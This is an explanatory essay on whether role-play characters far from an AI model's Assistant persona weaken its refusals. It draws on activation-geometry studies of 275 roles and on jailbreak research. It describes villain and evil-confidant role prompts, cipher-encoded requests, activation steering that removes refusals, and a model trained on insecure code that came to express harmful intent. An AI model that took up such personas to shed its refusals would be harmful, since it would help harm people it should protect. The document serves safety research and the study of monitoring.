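# Does a character's distance from the assistant persona predict jailbreak success?

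## What does it mean to say that refusals belong to the assistant character?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. A chat model is a large language model that its developer has further trained to answer users and to refuse some of their requests. It will usually refuse to help with a burglary, for example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, while others state it openly and tell the model to play a character, such as a villain or an expert without scruples. That instruction can come in the user's message or in the system prompt, the block of instructions that a business or a researcher places before the conversation. System prompts also set up harmless roles, such as a tutor.

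The character-bound safety account is one explanation of why giving a model a role might change whether it refuses, even though the request and the possible harm stay the same. On this account, refusals belong to the helpful and harmless Assistant persona, the character the model plays by default, rather than to the model as a whole. When the model plays another character, it loses them to some degree. The account predicts that the less a character resembles the Assistant, the less the model will refuse while playing it.

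### One model, many characters

The account starts from pre-training, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. This text is full of people. To continue a politician's speech, or a scene in which a man must write a reference for a colleague competing with him for the same job, the model has to keep track of what each person knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens the pre-trained model to an author who must work out the psychology of the characters in a story. It calls these characters personas, which include real people, fictional figures and AI systems.

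A pre-trained model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines as it would any other speaker's. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same work for general readers, calls this stage pure roleplay. The developer then post-trains the model, reinforcing accurate and helpful replies and discouraging harmful ones. The central claim of the persona selection model is that the model still plays a character after post-training, which has defined that character in more detail.

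Marks and colleagues put this in terms of probability. A pre-trained model carries many hypotheses about the Assistant (that it is helpful, or rude, or manipulative), and each training example counts as evidence among them. If an example pairs an input *x* with a reply *y*, the weight on a candidate character *c* changes roughly as in Bayes' rule:

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Each training example shifts weight toward characters who would have given the reply it contains. After thousands of examples in which the Assistant declines to help with crimes, little weight remains on characters who would have helped. But the trained model still has a distribution over characters, and the text of a conversation continues to shift it.

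Much of the support for this picture comes from unexpected side effects of training. A model trained to slip security holes into code went on to express a wish to harm people. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to play the sort of person who sabotages code unprompted, and that such a person is malicious. The broader malice did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, because writing bad code on request reveals little about anyone's character. These findings came before the persona selection model was named, and they support it less than they would if it had predicted them. Work on model internals also supports the picture. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in models' activations that runs from the average played character to the default assistant, and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers"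 a model to the Assistant's end.

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas matter but unsure how much anything else does. They discuss views ranging from one in which the underlying network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, to one in which the network is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behavior comes from the characters. They also expect post-training to grow, which could make models less persona-like, though their informal impression is that its rapid growth in 2025 did not make thinking in terms of personas less useful.

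### From the picture to the prediction

The argument about jailbreaks needs several steps beyond this, and they are not equally secure.

The hypothesis that a character's distance from the assistant persona predicts jailbreak success treats refusal as a trait of the Assistant. That is plausible, since nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which the Assistant is the one refusing, but some of the observations in *The Persona Selection Model* are evidence against it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no user or Assistant in it, the model changed the subject every time. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that something like a content filter may act on the whole simulation, no matter who is speaking. To the extent that refusals work like that, changing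 the character will not remove them.

For refusals to belong to the assistant character, a role instruction must also make another character more probable, and trained behaviour must appear and disappear with the character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) demonstrates this for quirks, not refusals. The researchers trained a model on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character had an odd habit, such as mentioning bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character mentioned crows instead. In ordinary chat afterwards, the Assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. So training can tie a behaviour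 to a type of character, and a prompt that changes the character can suppress the behaviour.

The same experiments fit the persona selection model less well than this suggests. Stories about humans give no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and no familiar character talks about bees when contradicted. *Story Imprinting* therefore describes the transfer as a matching of similar internal states, which does not require selecting a ready-made character.

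The new character must also have traits of its own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and used the choices to estimate how strongly each persona favoured each task. An evil persona's preferences were only mildly opposed to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.146. A simple predictor trained on the model's activations while it played the Assistant still forecast the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.243. Different characters seem to have different preferences that depend on some of the same machinery inside the model.

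Put together, these steps say that the chance of a refusal is a weighted average over characters:

P(refusal) = Σ P(*c* | context) × *r*(*c*)

Here *r*(*c*) is the chance that character *c* would decline the request. In an invented example, the Assistant declines 97% of harmful requests and a pirate declines 40%. If the Assistant has 98% of the weight and the pirate has the rest, the model declines about 96% of them. If a role instruction raises the pirate's weight to 70%, the model declines about 57%.

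In the formula, refusals depend on the character, but distance from the Assistant is not a term. A character can be very unlike a chatbot and still refuse to help with a burglary. Predicting jailbreak success from distance therefore requires a further premise, that *r*(*c*) falls as *c* becomes less like the Assistant. This premise is the weakest step in the argument, and most of the disagreement is about it.

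### A refusal that disappears is not yet a harmful answer

Studies measure the outcome in two ways. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer which a human or automated judge rates as harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%.

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests. With no assigned role, the model refuses 95, gives harmful answers to 2, and gives vague or irrelevant answers to the other 3. The researcher then asks the model to play a ghost who speaks in riddles and sends the same requests. This time it refuses none, gives harmful answers to 5, and responds to the other 95 with harmless verse. The refusal rate has fallen from 95% to zero, but the attack success rate has risen from 2% to just 5%, so a researcher who counted only refusals would overestimate how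 much less safe the model had become.

Refusals can fall by much more than harmful compliance rises. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) put 32 harmful requests to Claude v1.3, which declined all of them. When they wrote the requests in a simple letter cipher, it declined 6%, but only 3% of the replies were harmful. The other 91% were unclear, a category that covers replies that miss the point or show no understanding. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) altered a small Llama model's activations as it wrote, to push it towards a compliant persona. Its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%, but they classed only 42% of the replies as real compliance and 56% as degenerate text.

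The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. On those same Llama replies, one automated judge put the rate at 7%, while another rated 42% unsafe. Rates from studies that used different judges are therefore hard to compare, and a small difference between them means little.

### Three versions of the prediction

The claim that "refusals weaken away from the Assistant" can mean at least three things. In the *distance-only* version, the risk depends only on how much a character differs from the Assistant, whatever the differences are. In the *values* version, distance weakens the Assistant's influence, and what happens then depends on what the character cares about. In the *any-role* version, being given a role, or just an unusual context, is enough to weaken refusals, whatever the character's distance from the Assistant.

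Three invented characters show where the versions part. The ghost and the warlord are meant to be equally far from the Assistant.

| Version | Gentle ghost (far) | Murderous warlord (far) | Honest accountant (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-only | Many more harmful answers | Many more harmful answers | Little change |
| Values | Little change | Many more harmful answers | Little change |
| Any-role | Some increase | About the same increase | About the same increase |

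Under all three versions, a villain should do more harm than the plain Assistant, so a quick test that compares only those two can't show which version is right. The ghost and the accountant are more useful cases because the versions make different predictions about them.

There are early hints against the distance-only version. In the two small models that Zhong and Li studied, the internal direction for a compliant persona was almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of 0.10 and 0.13 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). A persona can apparently stop refusing without moving far along that axis. However, Zhong and Li produced the persona by intervening on activations, and a character that a user asks for in words might behave differently. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in such systems, adds that research on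 emergent misalignment (the insecure-code results and similar findings) has revealed a second privileged persona besides the Assistant, which researchers usually describe as evil. If so, a villain prompt may move the model into a separate region that already exists, and harm would then increase suddenly, whereas the distance-only version predicts a gradual increase.

The any-role version also has some support. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) put language models through classic psychology experiments, including one in which the subject divides rewards between arbitrary groups. Models without a persona often refused to take part, and assigning either of two personas sharply reduced those refusals. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether any role would have done the same. Testing that would require a persona with no traits, such as a bare name. *Persistent Personas?*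 (2025) found that models with assigned personas at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. They also refused more harmless requests, so the role seems to have blurred the line between what to answer and what to decline rather than simply loosened refusals.

A role can also make a model refuse more often. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one standard test set. This rules out the simplest view, that any role weakens refusals, and fits the view that refusals depend on the character's values. It fits equally well with the model following an instruction to be careful.

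### Explanations that need no character

That more ordinary explanation belongs to an older family. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that safety training fails in two ways, neither of which involves a persona. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing means disobeying a detailed instruction or breaking an established pattern. Wei and colleagues include role-play jailbreaks in this category and see the character mostly as a way to deliver a dense set of instructions.

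*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* provides evidence that instructions can be enough to get harmful answers without assigning a character. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of 32 requests when asked plainly. This rose to 25% when the prompt only restricted how the answer could be worded, and fell to zero when those restrictions were inverted. A prompt that cast GPT-4 as an evil confidant never succeeded as an ordinary user message, but the same role in the system prompt got harmful answers to 53% of requests, even though the character was equally distant from the assistant both times. Someone who thinks refusals belong to the assistant character can reply that a system prompt is stronger evidence about who is speaking, and so makes the model more likely to answer as the villain. That is a fair reply, but it means a study has to measure more than distance.

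The other failure is *mismatched generalization*. Pre-training covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some prompts that it was never trained to refuse. Unusual characters could be one such gap. They would then weaken refusals because they are rare in the safety data, whatever their values. Rare characters also tend to be unlike the Assistant, so this explanation can make nearly the same predictions as the distance-only version. Claude v1.3 fits it well. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained the model against harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. In those roles it even declined a harmless control request. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack of another kind succeeded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks, with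 the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training didn't cover the combination.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compared harmful requests with and without a role-play frame in several models. With the frame, average refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and test set, to 0–10.4%. In most of the models, the framed version also dropped the usual system message, so the role may not account for the whole drop. The paper also measured how closely the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests resembled its normal form. Where role play had overturned a refusal, the similarity was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins.

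So the models still detected the harm, but the signal had faded by the time they started to reply. That counts against the simplest form of mismatched generalization, in which an unfamiliar prompt keeps the model from detecting harm. It does not distinguish between competing objectives and the character-bound account, because the model would still detect the harm whether an instruction outweighed the refusal or the character didn't care. To separate those two accounts, an experimenter has to keep the instruction's wording, length and position the same and change only which character the model plays.

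## How is a character's distance from the assistant measured?

To test whether distant characters refuse less, a researcher needs a numerical measure of distance. People can rank characters only roughly by intuition. Most would place a consultant nearer to the Assistant persona than a ghost, but few could say whether a ghost is farther away than a pirate. Lu and colleagues calculated distance using the model's internal activity, so their measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the characters.

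A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If a model's activations gather in one region when it plays a ghost and in another when it plays an accountant, researchers can calculate the distance between the two characters.

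### Mapping 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three chat models whose internals are open to inspection. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including human ones such as editor, gamer and jester, and nonhuman ones such as ghost, oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and one set of 240 questions for all the roles to answer. The questions are meant to draw different answers from different personalities. For example, one asks how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work.

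Five prompts and 240 questions give 1,200 answers per role. The researchers collected another 1,200 answers from each model as itself, some with no system prompt and others with instructions to respond normally.

A model told to be a pirate may say that it is an AI and then give advice in somewhat nautical language. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, therefore sorted the answers into three groups: fully in role, partly in role (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes) and not in role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that were not in role and kept the other two groups separate, so one role could produce both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" entry. Each entry needed at least ten answers.

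For each entry they averaged the middle layer's activations over the tokens of the answers. The result is a role vector, a single point that stands for the character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which builds its vectors in much the same way, writes the calculation as a formula:

v(*p*) = (1/*n*) × Σ mean activation over the tokens of answer *i*

Here *p* is the persona and the sum runs over its *n* answers. Every character answers the same questions, so averaging should remove much of what is specific to a topic and leave what is specific to the character.

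Each model produced between 377 and 463 role vectors. Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variation, and so on. Although the full space has thousands of dimensions, four of these directions, or components, accounted for 70% of the variation among role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Persona space is the smaller space defined by these components, which capture most of the difference between characters.

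On 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

### From the map to a single number

In all three models, the first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. This suggested measuring likeness to the assistant more directly, by subtracting the average of the fully in-role vectors from the average activations of the default assistant.

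*a* = mean default activation − mean role vector

This difference, *a*, is the Assistant Axis. To find where a reply lies on it, one computes the projection of the reply's average activations *h*:

projection = (*h* · *a*) / ‖*a*‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. Geometrically, the projection is the position on the axis where a perpendicular from the point *h* lands. The higher the projection, the more the reply resembles the default assistant rather than role play. A character's distance is the gap between its projection and the assistant's. The scale differs between models, so a gap of 10 in Qwen may not be equivalent to a gap of 10 in Llama.

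The axis and the first component point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two are not identical. Some later papers, including *Where is the Mind?*, use the name "Assistant Axis" for the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the first component isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a predecessor of one of their three models, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component.

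### Does the axis measure likeness to the assistant?

The axis points towards the default assistant by design, so the assistant's high projection on it is not by itself evidence that the assistant is extreme among the characters. The first component is a fairer test, because Lu and colleagues calculated it from the role vectors and only then checked where the default assistant fell. They scaled each component so that the most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. On the first component, which captures the largest difference among the characters, the assistant was 0.03 from the end. On the other nine components they examined, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle.

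The roles also fall in a similar order across models. For every pair of models, the roles' positions on the first component had a correlation above 0.92. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 240 personality traits instead of roles, the first component ran from traits like conscientious, methodical and calm to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter.

This evidence is slightly weaker because the component analysis included the partly in-role vectors, which come from answers where the model still called itself an AI. Qwen's 275 roles produced 463 vectors, so at least 188 roles supplied both a fully and a partly in-role vector. Some of the spread along the first component may therefore come from how completely the model took up a role, regardless of the role.

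The axis is easy to reproduce. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, about the same as the similarity between two runs of their own procedure (0.969). The 30 roles include a hacker, a prisoner and an angel but no outright villain, so the direction does not depend on having villains in the average.

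The measurement depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions and built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages. The similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In all 30 languages, the plain assistant, which had not been asked to play a character, also lay farther from the assistant end of the English axis than it did in English. The shift was largest for languages with little text on the web. A low projection on the English axis therefore does not always mean that the model has changed character.

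Part of the axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's answers through the pre-trained version of Gemma and found nearly the same first component, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. Some resemblance was likely because both versions were reading the same text. But Anthropic also reports that in pre-trained models the assistant end of the axis is associated with human helpers such as therapists, consultants and coaches. If so, the axis measures how much a speaker resembles a helpful professional, which a model can represent before it is trained to refuse. Only tests with harmful requests can show whether refusals later became linked to this direction.

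### The far end is strange rather than evil

The roles nearest the assistant on the first component are mostly office jobs: consultant, reviewer, evaluator, analyst and examiner. The five farthest are ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard in Llama, and bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet and romantic in Gemma. These distant characters are theatrical, solitary or fantastical. Some, such as the wraith, may be menacing, but others, such as the hermit and the romantic, are not wicked. Traits follow the same pattern. In Qwen, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" are associated with the assistant end of the axis, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" with the other.

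An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant on the Assistant Axis. A character's morals seem to show up instead on Qwen's third component, which Lu and colleagues tentatively label "empathetic to blunt". The five roles at one end are hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler and robot, and the five at the other are caregiver, counselor, empath, idealist and healer. This component is orthogonal to the first by construction, so a role's distance from the assistant end of the first does not determine its position on the third.

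The list of distant characters also changes with the calculation. Lu and colleagues separately computed the cosine similarity between the default assistant's activations and each role vector, which takes every dimension into account. In Llama, the five characters least similar to the assistant by this measure were the procrastinator, the fool, the hoarder, the narcissist and the zealot. The ghost and the hermit were not among them. Someone who wants to test "the most distant characters" therefore has to choose which measure to use.

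### Two characters with the same distance

An invented two-dimensional example shows what a single number leaves out. The assistant is at (4, 0) and the average role is at (0, 0), so the axis is horizontal and a character's projection onto it is the first coordinate. The second coordinate represents whatever else distinguishes characters. A gentle ghost is at (−2, 3), a murderous warlord at (−2, −3) and a ruthless consultant at (4, −5).

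| Character | Position | Projection | Straight-line distance from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Gentle ghost | (−2, 3) | −2 | 6.7 |
| Murderous warlord | (−2, −3) | −2 | 6.7 |
| Ruthless consultant | (4, −5) | 4 | 5 |

The ghost and the warlord have the same projection and the same straight-line distance from the assistant, √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7, although they are 6 units from each other. More precise measurement would not distinguish them, because any number based only on distance from the assistant will be the same for both. If they respond differently to harmful requests, their distance from the assistant cannot explain the difference.

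The consultant's projection onto the axis equals the assistant's, so it has not moved along the axis, even though the straight-line distance between them is greater than zero. A real example may be the compliant persona that Zhong and Li produced by altering activations in a direction almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis.

Measuring characters along more than one dimension would help. *Where is the Mind?* argues that one dimension cannot capture the meaningful variation across personas, and it lists directions that other researchers have found for single traits, including evil, sycophancy, apathy and humor. A direction for evil could separate the warlord from the ghost. However, these directions are not fully independent, and training that shifts a model along one tends to shift it along others. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* keeps the first three components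 of persona space when it trains detectors for deception and sycophancy.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the Assistant persona probably doesn't correspond to a straight line in activation space. Some of it may be stored in the model's weights without showing up in the activations.

### Does the model leave the assistant behind?

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model stops being the Assistant when it plays a distant character, though the word "distance" suggests that it does. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A feature often matches something a person can recognise, such as dogs or a formal tone. Researchers can therefore check which of the Assistant's features are still active when the model plays someone else.

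The researchers compared three settings in a small model, Gemma 3 4B. In the first, the model replied as itself. In the second, a system prompt assigned it one of four personas: a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy. In the third, it wrote a story with characters. All the material was emotional, because they expected emotion to bring out differences between speakers. They kept the features that were common and differed between settings, then strengthened and weakened each one to see how the text changed.

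Fifteen features made the output more like the Assistant, for example by adding offers of help or mentions of being an AI. Those tied to the Assistant's typical behaviour were active in about 82% of the samples where the model spoke as itself and in about 57% of the role-play samples. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active at least 99.5% of the time for the Assistant and all four personas. In stories, the features for the Assistant's behaviour and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples, except for one in an early layer. The result was similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

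Role play added a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its features was active in 8% of the Assistant's samples but in more than 90% of each persona's. On this evidence, an assigned persona is the Assistant with some of its features weakened, plus an immersive state and material specific to the character. The number of features that the Assistant and the personas share falls from 24 to nine in later layers.

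This complicates the character-bound safety account. The weighted average in the previous section assumes that each reply comes from a single character, but here the pirate would be partly the Assistant. If refusals come from the part of the Assistant that persists, an assigned villain should refuse less often than the Assistant but still refuse some requests. A villain inside a story might refuse fewer, even with the same projection.

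Danilov and colleagues did not test that prediction, because their personas were all benign and they did not measure answers to harmful requests. The contrast with stories may also be shallower than it looks. A story has no user to comfort, so a feature for comforting the user is unlikely to be active, and the Assistant could still decline to write the story. In 12 ten-turn emotional conversations, Llama's immersive feature rose to its usual role-play level by the fourth turn, but the model kept repeating safety refusals in three of them, which suggests that immersion and refusal can coexist.

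It is also an open philosophical question whether a persona is an altered Assistant, a new speaker built partly from the same machinery, or something in between. Danilov and colleagues compare this question to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its planks have been replaced.

Their results also show that it is hard to say which character is nearest to the Assistant. The teacher was closest in tone and subject matter, but the features that make a speaker more like the Assistant were strongest in the robot.

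### Other ways to measure distance

Measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Other measures do not need this access, and some agree well with activation distance. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, then asked the same model, speaking as the plain Assistant, whether it had written each summary. The greater the straight-line distance between a persona's average activations and the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's summaries (correlation −0.88). The distance also correlated at 0.73 with a statistical measure of how much better a persona could predict its own text than the Assistant could.

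Three quite different methods roughly agree on which characters are far from the assistant, perhaps because all three pick up style. When G. grouped the personas by which ones claimed which others' text, the alien and the teenager were grouped with the librarian and the professor, and the poet with the pirate and the dragon. An alien is very different from an assistant, but its summary of a news story may read much like a librarian's. The way a character phrases a summary is also weak evidence of whether it would help with a burglary.

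Rating each character on traits such as warmth, honesty and diligence, and comparing the profile with the Assistant's, would give more detail about how the character differs. But the result depends on which traits are listed. With 240 traits, Lu and colleagues found that the main division ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 trait directions inside a model and found that the main division, with 37% of the variation, concerned intellectual refinement and competence. Warmth against hostility came second, with 22%. Whether a kind fool or a clever sadist ranked as farther from the Assistant would depend on how much weight each division received. Trait lists also miss facts that are not traits, such as being dead or having lived in the fourteenth century.

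People or another model could rate how much each character resembles a helpful assistant. This takes little effort and works for any system. But a rater's idea of the character may not match the model's, and a single rating can hide the difference between two kinds of likeness, as with the teacher and the robot. Ratings can also make the result partly circular. Someone who rates how unlike a *harmless* assistant a murderer is will naturally count the murders, so if rated distance then predicts harmful answers, part of that result was already in the ratings. Projections taken from answers to everyday questions have less of this problem, but they don't avoid it entirely, since a demon's opinion of colleagues who steal credit also reveals something about its values.

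The method that takes the least computation is to compare a text embedding of the character's description with one of the assistant's description. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the Assistant Axis from an embedding of the user's last message alone. But an embedding of a role description cannot show whether the model took up the role. For example, the evil confidant that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 worked only as a system prompt, but its description would have had the same embedding in a user message.

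## Do more distant characters give more harmful answers?

More distant characters do give more harmful answers on average, but the relationship is weak. The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had Gemma, Qwen and Llama play each of the 275 roles and then asked them harmful questions.

Each conversation had two turns. In the first, a system prompt assigned the model a role, and the user asked one of ten questions unrelated to the role or to the second turn. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as one about ransomware attacks. Using every combination of 275 roles, ten opening questions and 440 harmful questions gives 1.21 million conversations per model.

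For each opening, the researchers recorded the projection of the model's first answer onto the Assistant Axis, which shows how far the model was from the Assistant persona before it was asked the harmful question. They also recorded the share of the 440 second answers that a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, classed as harmful.

The order of the measurements matters, since an answer that describes a crime might look unlike the Assistant only because of its subject. Lu and colleagues measured distance in an answer about something else, so the harmful content cannot have produced that distance.

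The harmful questions come from a 2023 dataset by Shah and colleagues, which covers 44 categories of harm and pairs its questions with villains likely to answer them. When Lu and colleagues asked the three models questions from this dataset without any role, 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. With the matching villains, the rate was 65.3% to 88.5%. The researchers chose the 275 roles in the distance experiment to cover a wider range of characters, not to get harmful answers.

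### How well distance predicts the harmful rate

The farther a model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more harmful answers it tended to give in the second turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, which Lu and colleagues call moderate.

A straight-line relationship with distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful rates, leaving most of it unexplained. These percentages are the squares of the correlations between distance and harmful rate.

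Knowing an opening's distance only slightly improves a guess at its rate. The typical error of a straight-line prediction is the standard deviation of the rates multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between distance and rate. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, someone who always guessed the average would typically be off by 10 points, and someone who used the distance would typically be off by 8.5 to 9.2 points.

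If distance and the rate of harmful answers both followed bell curves, the more distant of two random openings would have the higher rate about 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Chance in the second answers probably explains little of the remaining variation. For an opening with a true harmful rate of 10%, the sampling error over 440 questions is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small if some roles give harmful answers at high rates and others almost never do. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of how to test the safety of models with assigned personas, also found that the variance between personas was 39 to more than 1,000 times the variance between runs with different random seeds.

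The distance measurement is noisier. Each projection comes from a single answer, while the role vectors in the previous section average up to 1,200. A reply's position on the axis also depends heavily on the latest user message, so a practical question could bring a pirate closer to the Assistant than a question about his childhood would. This shouldn't favour any role, since all of them answered the same ten questions, but it adds noise and probably lowers the correlation. Danilov and colleagues built their own version of the axis using 40 neutral prompts that a user could as plausibly address to an assistant as to a talking dog. Prompts like these might reduce the problem.

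On the other hand, averaging over 440 questions makes prediction easier. Whether a single answer is harmful also depends on the question, so distance would predict single answers less well than it predicts rates.

### Safe near the assistant, mixed farther away

Distance predicts harmful answers well near the Assistant but poorly far from it, a difference that a single correlation hides. Openings near the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. Distant openings varied widely, with some characters giving harmful answers at substantial rates while others were harmless.

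Very different patterns can produce the same correlation. The table shows two invented sets of 20 openings, each with ten near the Assistant and ten far from it.

| Invented pattern | Harmful rates of ten near openings | Harmful rates of ten distant openings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance permits harm | All 1% | Seven at 1%, three at 20% | 0.42 |
| Distance causes harm | Five at 1%, five at 27% | Five at 13%, five at 39% | 0.42 |

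If distance caused harm by itself, every kind of character should become more harmful farther from the Assistant, as in the bottom row, and even the safest distant characters should be clearly worse than the safest near ones. In the top row, distance makes no difference to most characters. The highest rates of harmful answers rise with distance, but the lowest stay the same.

The description by Lu and colleagues matches the top row much better. They report, for example, that the demon gives more harmful answers than the angel, although the two are about equally distant. In their interpretation, leaving the Assistant persona "opens up the possibility" of taking on harmful traits. Anthropic's summary of the same experiment for general readers goes further, saying that deviation "greatly increases" this possibility. The paper's more cautious wording fits a moderate correlation better.

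In the top row, knowing that an opening is near the Assistant is enough to predict its rate exactly. For a distant opening, the best guess is the group's average of 6.7%, which is typically off by almost 9 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could use projections to notice when a deployed model is drifting from its intended identity. An alarm that went off for every distant opening in the top row would catch all three dangerous characters, but seven of its ten alarms would be false.

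The result counts against the distance-only version of the prediction, in which a gentle ghost should be as dangerous as a murderous warlord. It also counts against the simplest any-role version, because a reviewer is as much a role as a demon, yet openings at the Assistant's end rarely led to harmful answers. But that may be true only of questions asked without any further attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that everyday roles can considerably change how often jailbreak attacks succeed.

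### Is distance needed at all?

The data can't establish that "distance permits harm", meaning that a character needs both bad values and some distance from the Assistant before the model will give harmful answers. The results would look the same if only values mattered and the malicious characters on the list all happened to be far from the Assistant. Near characters would be safe because they are decent, and distant ones would vary because only some are decent.

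To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs a malicious character close to the Assistant, like the ruthless consultant in the previous section's invented example. The consultant should refuse harmful requests if distance is necessary, but help with them if only values matter. The 275-role experiment provides little evidence on this question because the roles nearest the Assistant are mostly respectable office jobs.

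Such a character may also be hard to create. Subversiveness is associated with the far end of the axis, so telling the model to play a consultant with criminal aims might also move it away from the Assistant. The measured distance would then partly reflect the character's values.

Lu and colleagues did not vary role and distance independently. Telling the model to be a demon moves it along the axis, but also gives it a demon's motives and way of speaking. The experiment can't show which of these changes leads to the harmful answers.

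Part of the correlation may reflect how well the instruction to play a character worked, rather than how unlike the Assistant the character was. Lu and colleagues used all 2,750 openings here, including those in which the model did not play its part, which they had discarded when mapping persona space. If a model told to be a saboteur replied that it was an AI and gave sensible advice, the opening would probably fall near the Assistant, and the model would probably go on to refuse harmful requests. That would still fit the character-bound safety account, since a model that remains the Assistant should keep its refusals. But it would be weaker evidence on whether more distant characters are more dangerous when the model plays them convincingly.

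One conversation in the same paper comes closer to holding the role constant. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. At first its answers were far from the Assistant, and it consistently gave unethical information. As the user asked for more practical explanations, its answers moved back into the Assistant's usual range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The role instruction never changed, so this is some evidence that distance matters apart from the role. However, this was a single conversation, the final request concerned a different crime from the earlier ones, and the original instruction was many messages back by then.

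This example also shows that distance can change between turns. In the 275-role experiment, the harmful question was a new message and may have moved the model before it answered. The first-turn projection therefore only predicts the model's position when it answered, and could be wrong if a character moved back towards the Assistant when the subject turned to crime.

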